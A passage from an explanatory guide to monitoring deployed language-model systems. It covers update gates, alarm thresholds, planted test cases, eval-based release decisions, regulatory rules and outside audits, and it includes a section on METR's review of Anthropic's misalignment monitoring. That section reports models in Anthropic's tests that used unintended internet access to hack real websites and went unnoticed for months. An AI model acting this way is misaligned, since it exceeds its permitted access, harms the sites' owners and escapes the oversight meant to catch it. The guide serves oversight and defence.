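| New language | Translated regression cases and a random sample of passed exchanges in that language |
| New attack | Several variants, along with harmless messages that resemble them |

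The operator controls most of these changes, but a provider can alter a hosted model without changing its name or address. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic post-mortem that describes three such faults, including a routing error that affected up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

One proposal is for the operator to inspect each model update as it would a delivery from a supplier. The operator first writes a production contract, a list of measurable rules for how the model must behave. It then sorts its test prompts by the kind of risk they cover, runs each prompt several times, and calculates a separate result for each category. A compatibility gate compares these results with the contract and holds back the update if any category fails. In the proposal's example of a coding assistant, 95 percent of database code must pass its tests,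 all structured output must have the right format, and no code may fail a security test.

Scoring each category separately matters because an average can hide a serious failure. The pharmacy's contract might require that the assistant answer at least 97 percent of harmless questions about orders and give no personal dosing advice in 500 attempts. A new model that did much better on orders but gave dosing advice five times would have a higher overall score and still fail.

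Chishti and colleagues tried the approach by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Code for logins and databases stayed mostly stable from one model to the next, but tasks that required structured output often broke. One database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They take this as a sign that the provider silently changed something, but it could easily have been chance, because a prompt that fails one time in ten will pass five runs in a row 59 percent of the time. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many runs are enough.

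The pharmacy can gate a model update only if the provider lets it stay on a fixed release while it tests the next one. If the provider changes the model silently, customers get the new behaviour before the weekly questions can detect it. The pharmacy then has to change its prompt, switch to a fallback model or hold certain answers for approval, so it should test the fallback in advance.

### Thresholds that oblige someone to act

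Workshop participants also told Rao and colleagues that it is often unclear what to do once monitoring finds an anomaly, or who is able to act on it. The pharmacy can settle this beforehand by attaching a required action to each threshold:

- If the duty manager doesn't acknowledge an alarm within 15 minutes, the system calls the deputy.
- If the dosing rule's precision falls below 80 percent, the engineer brings a proposed fix to the next monthly review, or a written reason for leaving the rule alone.
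- If a reviewer finds a missed violation that could have seriously injured someone, the duty manager opens an incident that day.
- If staff read fewer than 1,800 of the month's 2,000 random passes, the pharmacy makes no new releases until they catch up.

The last rule gives the people who want new features a reason to defend the review hours. The rule needs an exception for urgent safety fixes, because otherwise a shortage of reviewers could leave a dangerous fault unfixed.

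The monthly review should record a decision about each number that crossed its threshold, even if the decision is to do nothing. If a chart has led to no decisions for a year, someone should either set a threshold for it or remove it. False alarms also need to be reduced, because staff who get one every day will soon stop responding. The pharmacy can raise an alarm's threshold to do this, provided it also works out how much longer a real problem would go undetected.

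### Planted test cases

A month without alerts may mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor has stopped working. Operators can find out which by planting known violations and checking whether the monitor flags them. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags to check whether screeners notice them.

The pharmacy can plant test cases at four points. It can send a forbidden question every hour from a test account to check whether the guardrail still runs on the route customers use. It can add a bad answer to the log to check whether the judge flags it, and another to a reviewer's queue to check whether the reviewer catches it. It can also raise a false alarm once a month to measure how long the duty manager takes to respond.

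The planted cases have to look like ordinary exchanges, so staff should rewrite them regularly and hide the marker that identifies them. Staff must also leave them out of every count and training set. The pharmacy's 60 planted cases amount to two a day, so counting them as confirmed violations would raise the daily average from four to six, the increase its CUSUM chart is set to detect. The test account should also be unable to place or cancel real orders.

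If reviewers catch 57 of the 60 planted violations, their estimated recall is 95 percent, with a range from about 86 to 99 percent. That estimate applies only to violations like the planted ones. Planted cases can't include attacks nobody has thought of, so they can't replace the random sample.

Even a company with a large safety staff can overlook a gap for months. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. If the gap let traffic through unchecked, a planted test request on the same route could have revealed it on the first day.

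### When a test decides what ships

Operators want to use their tests to decide which changes to deploy. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, explains how doing so can destroy the evidence that the tests work.

His example is a customer-support agent. An offline test has a judge model decide whether the agent's replies resolve customers' requests correctly. What the company really wants to know is whether customers' problems stay solved, without a handoff to a human or another contact within seven days. It can measure that with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen customers the old or the new version and compares the outcomes. But A/B tests take time, so the company sets up a gate that uses the offline result x to choose between three actions:

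ship if P(true effect on customers ≤ 0, given x) ≤ α

drop if P(true effect on customers > 0, given x) ≤ α

otherwise, run an A/B test

Here α is how much risk of a wrong decision the company accepts. The company estimates these probabilities from past changes for which it has both an offline result and an A/B test. Agreement between the judge and human reviewers isn't enough, because a change can improve the replies in the offline test without solving more customers' problems. A judge that is more accurate on one version's replies than on the other's can also make a harmful change look like an improvement.

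A careful gate will send most changes to an A/B test. In Schultzberg's numerical example, the relationship is strong: true effects on the test explain 60 percent of the variation in effects on customers. Under his formula, with α at 5 percent, a change would ship only if it raised the test score by at least 3.8 percentage points, and would be dropped only if it lowered the score by at least 3.9. About nine changes in ten would fall between those limits. When he applied such a gate to 183 real experiments from the website Upworthy, it sent all of them to an A/B test.

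Once the gate is in use, the company runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores, so it stops learning whether the gate's decisions to ship or drop the others were right. Suppose the agent's developers get better at raising the judge's scores without solving more problems. High scores would stop predicting good outcomes, but the company would have no outcome data for high-scoring changes, and the results of the remaining A/B tests could look the same as before.

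Schultzberg's remedy is to run the A/B test anyway on a random share of the changes that pass the gate. The choice has to be random because managers would tend to pick changes they already doubted or wanted to show off. If necessary, the company can do the same with changes that fail the gate.

The pharmacy would make this mistake if it released every prompt that passed its regression set and then stopped comparing results. Suppose it makes 24 prompt changes a year and each has a one-in-five chance of making the answers worse despite passing. Auditing six at random gives a 74 percent chance of including at least one harmful change, compared with 36 percent for auditing two. The trial must also be large enough to detect the harm. A small operator should therefore audit every change that could affect dosing advice and sample randomly from the rest. For changes that failed the regression set,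 it can generate answers offline and have a pharmacist read them, so that no customer is exposed to a prompt that may be dangerous.

### What formal rules require

Some governments and regulators require monitoring to continue after launch. Australia's technical standard for government use of AI is unusually specific. Its *Statement 38* lists twelve criteria that agencies "must" meet. They have to test the system periodically, track drift against metrics chosen beforehand, and watch inputs and outputs for misuse and disclosure of sensitive information. They also have to monitor costs, security and unintended consequences, such as some groups not using the system at all.

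The rules about alerts and feedback are weaker. Under *Statement 37*, agencies "should" decide which thresholds trigger an alert, who receives it and how, and should use what they learn to improve the system. The pharmacy's monitoring failed in this area, which the rules leave optional. *Statement 38* requires a framework for managing problems and operators who know when to intervene, but an agency could have both and still send its alerts to a mailbox that nobody reads.

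Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require providers of those systems to run a post-market monitoring system based on a written plan. Providers will have to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and check that it still complies with the law. Organisations that use a high-risk system will also have to monitor it, following the provider's instructions. If the pharmacy's assistant became high-risk, the Act would treat the pharmacy as the provider, so the pharmacy would probably have to write the plan itself.

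The Monetary Authority of Singapore put proposed guidelines on AI risk out for consultation in November 2025. Under these guidelines, banks, insurers and other financial institutions should keep an up-to-date inventory of their AI, rate how much each use matters, and apply controls in proportion, including monitoring and change management. The inventory helps because an institution can't monitor a chatbot if it doesn't know that a department has launched one.

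| Rule | Work that someone has to repeat | How an organisation could comply on paper |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement 37* | Send reports and alerts, and act on what they show | Set up a dashboard that nobody uses |
| *Statement 38* | Test periodically and monitor a long list of risks | Run the same 50 easy prompts once a year |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Write a plan with tiny samples and long intervals |
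| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Update the inventory and monitor in proportion to risk | Rate the system as unimportant |

None of these rules specifies how many exchanges to read or how many hours to spend. A single number would suit few systems, because a chatbot that recommends shampoo needs much less review than one that discusses painkillers. But without a number, an inspector has to judge whether the monitoring is actually being done. The plan alone can't show that, so the inspector should also ask for last month's labels and the time at which a named person answered the last alarm.

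### Checks by outsiders

One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues how anyone can trust a company to monitor its own compliance when failures are so common. Another complained that outside evaluations tend to be one-offs.

A review of Anthropic's safety monitoring shows what an outsider can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low. The report counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable, fully informed person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. This applies even if nobody can observe the computation and the output looks harmless. The low rating rests partly on the argument that Anthropic monitors how its models behave inside the company and would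 probably notice a serious problem. Such monitoring differs from running a guardrail for customers, but it can fail for the same reasons.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

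The blogger thezvi raises a similar doubt in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In three incidents during Anthropic's tests, models that had unintended access to the internet hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so it could reveal weaknesses that Anthropic had written down but hardly any that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, and those changes didn't alter any conclusions.

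Anthropic had already promised outsiders more access. Five days before the review, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results.

More access didn't let the public see more of the evidence. METR's next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used internal data to assess how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. When a British parliamentary committee asked about this, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed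 with the study's conclusions. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, but declined to give the committee the missing material.

The pharmacy could arrange a much simpler check by paying an outside pharmacist to spend one day each quarter rereading about 400 exchanges that its staff have labelled. Half could come from exchanges marked as violations and half from those marked as harmless. The outside pharmacist should choose the exchanges at random, because a sample picked by the pharmacy could leave out its worst mistakes. The contract should let the pharmacist report directly to the medical director and record any request that the pharmacy refused.
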